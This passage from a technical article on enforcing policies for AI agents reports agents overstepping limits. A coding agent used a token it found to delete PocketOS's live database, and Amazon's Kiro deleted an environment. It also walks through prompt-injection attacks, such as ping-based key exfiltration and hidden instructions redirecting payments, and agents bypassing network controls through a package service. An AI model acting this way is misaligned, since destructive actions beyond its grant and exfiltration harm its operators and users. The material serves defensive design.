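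"Verified" can also describe the rules themselves. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate instructions into what they call "formally verified policies" in Cedar. A deterministic program checks that the rules are syntactically valid, fit the schema and don't contradict each other, and that none is vacuous. Another language model judges whether they match the original instructions. The program's formal checks help to establish that c meets A, but they do not prove that c satisfies R, and a limit of 2,000 euros would pass them.

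### VeriGuard: policies proved against contracts

VeriGuard, a system from Google, applies proof to the configuration instead of the engine. As Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe it, a user states a security rule in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a policy function, a short Python program that allows or denies an action. A language model also writes a contract for the function, made up of preconditions and postconditions. A program called Nagini then tries to prove the statement

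{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the preconditions hold when the policy function p starts, p will finish and the postconditions will hold.

For the refund agent, p might allow a refund if the amount is at most 200, with the postcondition that p never allows more than 200. The proof would catch an error in p, such as a missing case. But if the language model misread the limit as 2,000 when it wrote both p and the contract, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check by hand that the contract matches the user's intent. VeriGuard can also run without a user, and then resolves ambiguities by choosing the most plausible reading.

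The facts passed to p as arguments are a bigger weakness, because a language model extracts them from the text around each action while the agent is working. In one example in VeriGuard's instructions, someone asks the agent to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The extraction returns addresses for both, although the second address appears nowhere in the text. A proved rule against emailing outsiders would then be applied to a guessed address.

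In tests on a benchmark of attacks against agents, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four language models. The proof probably contributed little to this result, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate of attacks fell from 53.5% to zero before they added formal verification. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, though the agent then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

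On another benchmark, which tests whether web agents respect restrictions on particular users, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1% of the forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate. If the proofs of those policies succeeded, the errors must have come from the contracts or the extracted arguments.

### Rules and actions without a definite meaning

Every theorem so far assumes that M exists, which requires the rules to have an exact meaning for every possible call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that this is often untrue of agents. It says that guarantees of enforcement depend on a policy written in a formal language with precise semantics, and typically on a well-defined set of actions, such as an operating system's system calls. Many agents, however, combine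 tools as they go, visit arbitrary web addresses and carry out sequences of actions of any length. Their policies also contain terms such as "sensitive data", whose meaning depends on the context.

A case involving Claude Code shows how a gate's rules can be written in terms that miss the hazard. The program asked for a person's approval before many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it let the agent run "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. An attacker hid instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and put them in the name of the computer to ping. To find that computer, the machine sent the name, including the keys, to a server that the attacker controlled. A proof that the gate enforced its list of commands would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out this attack, because the list was based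 on the names of commands rather than on whether they could send data off the machine.

The argument applies fully to a coding agent with a shell, where one permitted command can have a very wide range of effects. The shop's refund agent is much easier to handle, because it has three tools, typed arguments and a numeric limit.

Even with a small vocabulary, someone has to show that the formal rules match the written policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the two should agree on every decision in every state the deployment can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous and any automatic judge of its meaning can be wrong.

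The paper also discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal evaluations in 2026. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach a service that fetched software packages, and they got it to make other requests for them. A gate on the direct route would not have checked those requests, because they went through the package service.

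### An inventory for the refund agent

The shop can put its own list on one page. Each row gives a condition that must hold, the person responsible for it, the source that would settle a dispute about it, and the evidence so far. The shop is imaginary, and the entries show what its list might plausibly look like shortly before launch.

| Item | Owner | Source of truth | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
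| The engine does what the configuration specifies | Gate's supplier | Published model of the engine | Proofs about the model, random tests of the production engine |
| The configuration meets the engine's assumptions | Engineer who wrote it | Engine's manual and the tool schemas | The validator accepted this version, and the limit is in a permit rule |
| The rules allow refunds only up to 200 euros | Head of customer service | Written policy | Tests with 200 and 201 euros |
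| The policy covers the ways to lose money | Head of customer service | List of hazards, past losses | None for repeated refunds on one order |
| The amount is in euros | Payments engineer | Payment service | One test refund, compared with the bank statement |
| The order belongs to the customer | Database engineer | Order database and login token | None, because the model supplies the order number |
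| Every refund passes through the gate | Security engineer | Payment service's log | Firewall rule, not yet tested |
| The gate runs and enforces the approved configuration | Operations manager | Approved file | Version number matches, mode not yet checked |

One named person should be responsible for each row, even if a supplier or another team does the work. At La Milesse, several organisations each assumed that another had validated the speeds. A row for speed limits with an empty last column would have been hard to overlook.

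The gaps call for different kinds of work. Only the head of customer service can decide whether a customer may have two refunds for one order, and the engineers cannot write a rule until that is decided. To check who placed an order, the shop needs either a gate that can read the database or a payment service that makes the check itself. The gap in the last row takes a minute to deal with, because it concerns a single setting. AWS lets customers choose whether a gateway enforces its policy decisions or only logs them. Logging alone is useful during a trial, but if nobody changes the setting afterwards, the gate will log every forbidden refund and let it through.

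Until the shop has closed these gaps, it should not describe the gate simply as "verified". An accurate description would be: "The supplier has proved properties of a model of the engine and tested the engine against that model. We have tested the 200-euro limit. We have not yet shown that the order belongs to the customer, that refunds cannot bypass the gate or that the gate is in enforcing mode. We have no rule on repeated refunds."

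## Turning a written policy into rules a gate can enforce

The written policy is the standard for judging the refund rule in the shop's inventory, but somebody first has to turn that policy into a rule. The equivalent step on British railways is writing the control tables. The shop has only one sentence about money to convert. Most organisations have longer documents, full of exceptions and phrases that staff understand without explanation, and a gate will not enforce any part of the document that is missing from the rules.

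### Where policies come from

A company may already have a manual for its staff. Developers write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. Programmers who use coding agents keep instruction files in their projects, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 such instruction files from 64 popular software projects. A language model split them into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses.

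Of the 1,361 policy statements, 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or writes, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes". A gate on actions cannot check these. Another 38% depended on the contents of files. A program could check 29% by looking at a single action, and the other 16% only by tracking several, as with "Run the full test suite before committing".

Most of the statements that a program could check were still incomplete. Only 26.4% included everything a rule would need, as "Never push to main directly" does. Another 64.2% had gaps that someone who knows the project could fill. The instruction about the test suite, for example, doesn't specify which command runs the tests. The remaining 9.4%, such as "Do not update dependencies without approval", depended on the task. About 300 of the 2,116 statements, or one in seven, could therefore become rules without further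 information.

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, lets the coding agent fill the gaps itself, because the agent has already read the project. The agent can add restrictions but cannot loosen any rule that was in place before it started. In Zheng and colleagues' view, the agent's own rules help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes but do not protect against one under an attacker's influence.

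### Writing the rules by hand

The simplest method is for an engineer to read the policy and write the rules. Reddy and colleagues did this for four parts of the airline policy in τ²-bench, the benchmark with the simulated help desk described earlier. One gate checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, and another checks baggage charges. A third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to any record the agent has not read.

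The rate of completed tasks also rose in a second, larger set of runs, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The same people wrote the gate that made 40 mistaken refusals, working from the same policy, so the quality of one rule is a poor guide to the quality of another. All four gates let a call through if their own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid needless refusals, but a shop would probably want a refund gate to block the call if it crashes.

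Four gates cover only a small part of a policy that runs to hundreds of lines. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote several dozen rules by hand for the same airline and a similar number for a retailer. They wrote the rules in Datalog, a logic language originally designed to query databases, and enforced them with a gate called FORGE. Averaged over three leading models, the share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer.

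Coding rules on this scale takes a lot of skilled work, and people tend to stop early. In one project on agents that handle medical records, the researchers coded only 23 of the 88 rules in their policy.

### Letting a model write rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.

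A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the old policy with the new one. The new policy takes effect at once unless it permits something the old one blocked, in which case it needs approval. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This might fool the model into proposing a policy that allows the tool for sending email, but the solver would detect the expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

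Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the initial policy alone cut it to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. In the main test, however, the approver accepted every expansion, so the 1.0% came from the good policies the model wrote, and the solver's check cannot have contributed to it.

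A policy derived from a request can contain only what the request reveals. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. Three quarters of these were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. The policy could not restrict payments to the right account, so it allowed the attacker's account number. Yu and colleagues have a competing system, but the explanation is convincing.

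A more basic objection for the refund agent is that Progent relies on the user being honest, whereas the shop's user is the customer, who may be the one trying to get 450 euros. A policy written to suit the customer's request doesn't protect the shop from that customer. Progent also accepts fixed rules that take priority over those for the task, and the shop would have to put its refund limit in those fixed rules.

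### Compiling a policy document

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a whole policy document into rules before the agent starts work. VeriGuard also has a language model write its policies in advance, but NOMOS uses simpler checks instead of a prover and doesn't use a model once the gate is running. The NOMOS compiler has four passes.

- **Parse** splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from.
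- **Extract** gives each clause to a language model, which proposes rules. The model does not write code. It chooses a condition from a list that a person has prepared, to complete the phrase "block when", and names the tools the rule applies to. The pass runs five times, and only rules that a majority of the runs produce can survive.
- **Resolve** is an ordinary program that compares each proposed rule with the tool schemas and two small tables. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. The program repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
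- **Materialize** writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For instance, the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the reservation is in basic economy. The fixed list of conditions prevents a serious kind of error that occurred in an earlier version, where the model could phrase conditions freely and sometimes inverted them, blocking what the policy permitted.

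Yu and colleagues counted the defects that the third pass found in the τ²-bench policies.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | Customers must log in before the agent uses any tool, including the two login tools | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read | Customers must approve a look at a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
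| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | A condition about insurance applies to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | Customers must log in at a help desk that has no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | A rule about compensation applies to every call | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

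After the compiler merged duplicates, ten rules remained for the airline and five for the retailer. In a separate test without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A much stronger language model made some of the same errors, including a login rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

Most of these defects make the gate refuse too much, which staff would notice within minutes. The missing argument can be more dangerous. In the AgentDojo version of NOMOS, a condition that reads a missing argument is never true, so the rule never blocks anything. One such rule looked for an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument was named "recipients". On the Slack tasks, rules with this defect let 14.3% of attacks succeed, and none succeeded after the compiler repaired them.

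The checks consider one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass and still block the tools needed to satisfy the other.

### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can also be workable but wrong. A telecom company's policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that passed every check in the table but banned sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, the only time the company would want to send one.

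Yu and colleagues caught the problem with the telecom rule by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and counting how many calls each rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). It also applied to the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The sensible repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it for the reactivation tool.

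NOMOS flags a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of these calls to a given tool. No airline or retail rule reached that level, although one would have refused 5 of the 6 flight bookings. A refusal in a replay does not prove that the rule is wrong, because an agent can violate the policy and still complete the task, as happened in 52 of 239 successful retail runs. Somebody has to read the refused calls to decide whether the rule is wrong or the agent violated the policy.

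Replay also cannot test situations that are missing from the recordings, as Palumbo and colleagues found when they had a language model write Datalog rules for the airline. In their procedure, the model splits the policy into numbered requirements and labels each rule with the requirement it implements, so that a program can find any requirement or rule that lacks a counterpart. Then a model given only the finished rule describes it in ordinary language, and the procedure compares this description with the original text. Finally, the model revises the rules until their decisions on recorded conversations match those of a language model acting as judge.

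They ran the procedure five times, and each set of rules ended up matching the judge on every recorded decision. They then tried each set on three new tasks, five times per task. All 15 attempts succeeded under two of the sets, as they did under the hand-written rules, but only 10 succeeded under the worst set. Seven of the eight failures across the five sets were refusals of the same legitimate cancellation.

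The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling, such as a booking made within the past 24 hours. The customer's reason matters only if the claim rests on travel insurance, but the faulty rules always required an acceptable reason. The recordings contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge considered all three forbidden, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched them perfectly. The same model was both translator and judge, so a misreading common to both roles would have gone unnoticed, much as at La Milesse, where both checkers expected 170.

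Mondl and colleagues used replay to measure how much of a policy their generated rules covered. They reused the 88-rule policy for medical records, had a model translate it into Cedar and replayed recordings from a benchmark of medical agents. The rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, including almost all of those that the 23 hand-coded rules had allowed. They take this as evidence of wider coverage, and it may be. But a single rule against all writing would have blocked 100% of these runs, and they did not measure whether an agent could still do its job.

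### How far violations fell

With a small open model as the agent, 66.3% of the calls that changed the airline's data violated the policy. With the NOMOS gate, 2.6% did (3 of 116). For the retailer, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate, hand-written rules, because the compiled rules would have found few violations among calls they had already allowed.

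With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more of its tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, because a forbidden change usually makes the task fail. That increase could be due to chance, though the gain was clearer in the share of tasks that the agent completed several times in a row. The retail agent completed slightly fewer tasks with the gate, 50.2% compared with 52.4%, which could also be due to chance.

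The size of the reduction depends on how one reads the policy. The airline requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes". In NOMOS, each "yes" covers one attempt, so the agent must ask again even if the first attempt fails for a technical reason. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline's violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. FORGE's hand-written airline rules are looser still and accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation. If the airline has not decided which reading it intends, the gate will enforce whichever one the translator chooses.

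The reduction also depends on which clauses somebody remembered to check. The retail figure with the gate was originally 3.3%. An audit then showed that the hand-written rules missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added two rules and the figure rose to 6.9%, although the gate and the calls had not changed. The compiled rules had no equivalent of either clause.

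Palumbo and colleagues report a similar gap. Both τ²-bench policies limit the agent to one tool call at a time, but neither FORGE's rules nor the benchmark's scoring covers this limit. With the gate running, the airline agents broke the limit in 34% of the turns in which they used tools.

### Harmful calls that the rules allowed

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas of work and compiled each one. In banking, 46.5% of attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. The gate refused every call that would have paid the attacker or set a password the attacker chose.

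Yet in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made a payment that the user had not asked for. In most of these, the hidden instruction was to send the attacker the account number of someone the user had recently had dinner with. The agent paid the dinner companion instead. With a larger model, the agent made such payments in 11 of 140 attacks. They totaled $41,250, of which $40,000 was sent during a task where the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counts all of these as failed attacks because the attacker received nothing.

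Yu and colleagues explain that the policy permits such payments because money may go to anyone in the account's transaction history. The clause about recipients does permit them, but another clause forbids any change the account holder has not asked for, and nobody had asked for these payments. The compiled rule for that second clause treats a payment as requested if the recipient is already in the history, so for known recipients it adds nothing to the recipient rule. At least part of the loss therefore looks like an error in translating the policy into rules, not a gap in the policy.

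A similar weakness let a calendar entry through in one of 140 attacks on the travel tasks. The user had asked the agent to send an email, and a hidden instruction told it to create an entry about booking a particular hotel. The policy required the account holder to have requested the entry's title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had requested some change, so the request for an email satisfied it. In another run, the same model compiled the same policy into a stricter rule that would have refused the entry. Anyone who recompiles a policy should therefore compare the new rules with the old ones, even if the policy has not changed.

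In another case the rules matched the policy, but the policy was too weak. A user asked the agent to email a certain address, and an attack got the agent to include the user's passport and credit card numbers. The policy allowed this because it forbade sending such details only to addresses the user had not named. FORGE had a similar gap in AgentDojo's travel tasks. A user wanted a highly rated hotel in Paris below a certain price, and an attacker asked for the most expensive one on the same dates. FORGE's rules checked neither price nor rating, and the agent booked the attacker's choice in three runs.

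### Mistranslations in the refund rules

The refund agent's rules can go wrong in the same ways. Under the shop's policy, refunds above 200 euros go to a member of staff. A model might translate this as a rule that permits a larger refund once the agent has passed the case to staff. The agent could then pass on a request for 450 euros and pay it a second later, before anyone had looked at it. The rule includes both the limit and the handover to staff, so someone comparing it quickly with the policy might miss the problem.

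To find such errors, someone who did not write the rule should use the policy to write specific cases and the decision expected in each. Here the cases would include a refund of 150 euros, which the gate should allow, and one of 450 euros, which it should block both before and after the agent has passed the case on. Every exception in a policy needs at least one case that the gate should allow and one that it should block. A single permitted cancellation among the airline recordings could have exposed the faulty rules.

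It also helps to show the rule to a colleague who has not seen the policy and ask what it does. A reply such as "the agent can pay large refunds after telling staff about them" would be enough to tell whether the rule matches the policy. A language model can do this too, preferably a different one from the model that translated the policy. The shop should also list every policy sentence that has no rule, because reviewing the configuration won't reveal these omissions.

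### Hazards that the policy omits

Comparing the rules with the policy will not reveal hazards that the policy leaves out, such as repeated refunds on one order. To find those, the shop has to work back from the harm.

The medical policy has 88 rules partly because of a method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst takes each action a system can perform and asks when it would be dangerous to perform it, to leave it out, or to perform it at the wrong time or for too long. An analyst studying the refund tool would quickly find that the agent could refund an order twice, refund it before the customer has returned the goods, or send the money to a card the customer didn't use for the purchase. The head of customer service can then decide which of these dangers need rules. The retail policy in τ²-bench has a rule about the card, but the shop's policy does not.

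Tests with simulated attacks can reveal further omissions, but only if somebody reads the calls the gate allowed. In the banking tests, the success rate alone would not have shown the payments to known recipients.

### Rules that staff will switch off

Suppose the shop tries to stop refunds on other people's orders by requiring the customer to type the order number. Many customers will write only that their kettle is broken and leave the agent to look up the number. The gate will block all of these refunds, and staff will have to handle them by hand.

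NOMOS had this problem on AgentDojo, where many of its rules let the agent act only on people, files and addresses that the user had named.

| Kind of work | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office files and email | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
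| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay or have paid that person before. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article a colleague has posted, and the agent has to find the link itself. The gate cannot distinguish this from following an attacker's link.

Mondl and colleagues report from their own field testing that policies this narrow lead developers to disable the protection entirely. If the shop's staff did that because of the order numbers, they would also lose the 200-euro limit.

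Engineers can check the rules by replaying several weeks of ordinary conversations and counting the refusals for each rule and tool. Someone from customer service should read a sample and mark the mistaken ones. The gate can then run for a while in log-only mode while staff approve refunds themselves. If most of a rule's refusals are mistakes, the engineers should look for a better way to achieve its purpose. Here the gate could check in the database that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, who would then not need to know the order number.

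The engineers should rerun the forbidden cases each time they loosen a rule. Yu and colleagues' first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation from the account holder. AgentDojo's simulated users give one instruction and cannot confirm anything later, so the rule interfered with ordinary tasks. They replaced it with the requirement that the user had asked for the change. The original rule would probably have stopped the payments to known recipients.

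## Filling in allowlists, tool schemas and grants

A rule that matches the written policy can still permit the wrong call, because it relies on other entries in the configuration. The shop's rule permitting refunds of at most 200 protects the shop only if the refund tool takes amounts in euros, no other tool on the allowlist pays out money, and the agent cannot reach a token that works without the gate. Railway signalling relies on site data in the same way, as the wrong speed at La Milesse showed.

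Staff soon notice an entry that is too narrow, but when an entry is too broad everything still works, so the extra permission goes unnoticed until the agent uses it.

### Allowlists that match too much

An engineer usually writes the first version of an allowlist, often starting from the supplier's defaults. In coding agents, users add to it whenever they approve a command permanently.

A wildcard, usually an asterisk that stands for any text, can easily make the list too broad. Suppose the shop's engineer allows "payment_*" instead of naming the refund tool, because the payment service offers only that one tool. If the service later adds a tool named "payment_transfer", the agent can use it at once, without anyone at the shop editing anything. A review before that change would have found the entry harmless.

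*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, turns a user's approvals into wildcards. When the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to decide how many words of the command to keep. For git, the standard version-control tool, it keeps two, so approving a single "git commit" command permits "git commit *". This does little harm, because a commit only records changes on the user's own machine. But by the same table, approving one push to a draft branch would also approve a later push that overwrites the main branch.

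The order of the entries can matter too. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so a broad "allow" placed below a narrow "deny" cancels it. An engineer used to Cedar, where order makes no difference, could easily write an unsafe list for OpenCode.

### Grants broader than the task

A service's provider decides which permissions exist, and an administrator or developer chooses which ones to grant the agent. Even behind a good gate, grants limit the damage if the allowlist is wrong or a call bypasses the gate.

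Good figures on excess permissions come from a related practice, serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs small programs (functions) on demand. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 open-source AWS applications containing 1,293 functions. Their software inferred from each application's code which cloud operations it performs, then compared these with the permissions its developers had granted.

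The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, counting everything their wildcards matched, while the code needed 1,896. Wildcards explain most of that gap, since the 184 applications that used them held about 98% of all the permissions. The medians, which better represent an ordinary application, were nine permissions granted and one needed. In all, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed.

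Convenience seems to be a large part of the reason. In 88.6% of the applications, every function shared one set of permissions. One task-management application had five functions that each needed one operation on a database table. All five held the same six permissions, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

The software may somewhat undercount the permissions needed, because it misses operations that go through certain third-party libraries. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to run five applications with the reduced permissions and traced one failure to a permission they had wrongly removed, although deployment problems kept them from testing every function. An error of that size would hardly change the overall result.

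It is less clear how far the figures apply to agents. A serverless function runs the same code every time, so a program can work out which permissions the function needs. A general-purpose agent chooses its actions as it goes, so developers have a real reason to grant it more permissions, but they can also use this as an excuse to grant too many. The shop's refund agent is closer to the serverless case, because its three tools need only a few permissions.

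A grant can also become too broad without anyone changing it. Suppose the payment service at first offers only one permission for moving money, which covers both refunds and transfers, so the shop has to grant it. A year later, the service introduces a separate permission for refunds, but the shop's token keeps the old one. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that developers often neglect such updates because making them takes a lot of work.

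Providers also maintain ready-made sets of permissions, which they can change without the customer doing anything. One such set was meant to let AWS's support service see only information about stored files, but in December 2021 AWS accidentally added permission to read the files themselves.

### Two deletions within the agent's permissions

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's main database on 24 April 2026. Railway, a cloud company unrelated to trains, hosted the database.

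The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds. The project's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but did not prevent the agent from running them.

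Crane blamed Railway for giving every token full authority, with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" gave too much access.

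Both may be partly right. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they apply, not in what they allow there. A token for the test environment alone would have protected the live data. But PocketOS probably needed to manage its live service's domains, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions requested through this interface by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

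Nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the agent this token, so a list of deliberately granted permissions would have missed it. The list therefore has to include every credential in any file the agent can read.

The other incident involved Amazon itself. In December 2025, a service that AWS customers use to track their costs failed in one region. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to a summary of that report on the website of WIXX, an American radio station, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

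Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also cites employees who said Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a colleague's approval.

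These explanations are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. A person with the same role could also have deleted it, though that doesn't show how likely a person would have been to do so. The role was the part an administrator could have corrected beforehand. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### Tool schemas with missing or wrong labels

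The people who build a tool normally write its schema, and those who configure the gate tend to take it on trust.

Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP tool can carry four optional labels: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. A gate could use these labels to decide which calls need a person's approval.

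The labels are often missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found no malformed schemas, but 58.8% of the tools had no labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found a much lower share, 26.0%, among 98,291 tools. However, 45% of those tools came from one publisher, which fills in all four labels from a template. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47.2%.

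Even tools that can do serious harm often lack a warning label or a confirmation step. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 1,000 MCP repositories that about 70% of destructive tools (plausible range 43% to 88%) had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own. Of 41 open-source clients, meaning applications and developer kits that connect to such tools, 32 had no approval step by default, and in 39 a destructive label made no difference. The developer of one tool server had turned off its own confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", although most of the clients studied don't do this by default.

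The MCP standard treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, and a gate can do the same. Yao and colleagues calculated that if 25 of the applications did so, the share of combinations of application and destructive tool that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that their developers had labelled as safe. But users would have to approve calls to 82.6% of the harmless tools in the sample, up from 32.5%, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

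A language model could supply the missing labels instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. If a user had banned one kind of action, such as deletion, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools of that kind. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary tools is probably lower.

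Both the model and the people in Yan's test relied on the developers' descriptions, which can be false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, had a language model compare descriptions with the underlying code. It found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and about a quarter of these were side effects that the description left out. According to its description, one tool for trading on an exchange would ask for the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately. An engineer who believed the description could reasonably have decided that the gate didn't need to ask for approval as well.

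### Missing arguments

When a call leaves out an argument, the tool can fill in a default that the gate never checks. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. If the agent asks for a new repository and gives only its name, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. A rule that forbids calls with "private" set to false would allow this call in both versions, and under 1.3 the company's code would become public. A safer rule permits the call only if it explicitly sets "private" to true, which gave a private repository in both versions.

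Comparing schemas after each update would have caught that change, but it would miss others. For example, the database tool DBHub has a read-only mode, but version 0.22.2 can still alter the database in that mode. Version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, but its schema is identical, so only running the call can reveal the difference.

A schema can also lack an argument that the tool needs for safety. If the payment service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again and pay the customer twice. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an MCP label can describe a tool as safe to call twice but cannot make it safe. For that, the refund tool would need another argument, a unique number for each refund, so that the payment service could recognise a repeated request.

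### Changed units

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes its amount in cents, and the engineer writes a rule that permits amounts up to 20,000, which is 200 euros. The payment service then releases a version that takes the amount in euros. The argument is still a whole number named "amount", so the rule still fits the schema and the validator accepts it.

A customer now asks for a refund of 450 euros. The model reads the tool's new description and proposes 450. The engine correctly finds that 450 is below the limit of 20,000 and allows the call, so the service pays 450 euros. The same check would allow a single refund of up to 20,000 euros.

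| Limit in the rule | Unit the service uses | Largest refund permitted | What the shop notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Cents | 200 euros | Refunds work as intended |
| 20,000 | Euros | 20,000 euros | Ordinary refunds still work |
| 200 | Euros | 200 euros | Refunds work as intended |
| 200 | Cents | 2 euros | The gate blocks almost every refund |

The dangerous row is hard to detect because every ordinary refund is still correct. A customer owed 150 euros receives 150 euros. Tests that send 20,000 and 20,001 to the gate also give the expected results, because the gate compares numbers without checking their units. The only symptom is that the gate stops refusing anything, so the shop should investigate a sudden drop in refusals as well as a sudden rise.

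If the service's developers forget to update the description, the model will keep writing 15,000 for a refund of 150 euros, and the customer will receive 15,000 euros. The mistake is expensive, but it will show up on the first bank statement.

The simplest protection is to put the unit in the argument's name. If the argument is called "amount_cents" and the tool switches to euros, the name should change too, and the old rule will no longer find its argument. In Cedar, this kind of error in a permit rule blocks the call. The shop should also repeat its test refund after every tool update.

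### Permissions that users set themselves

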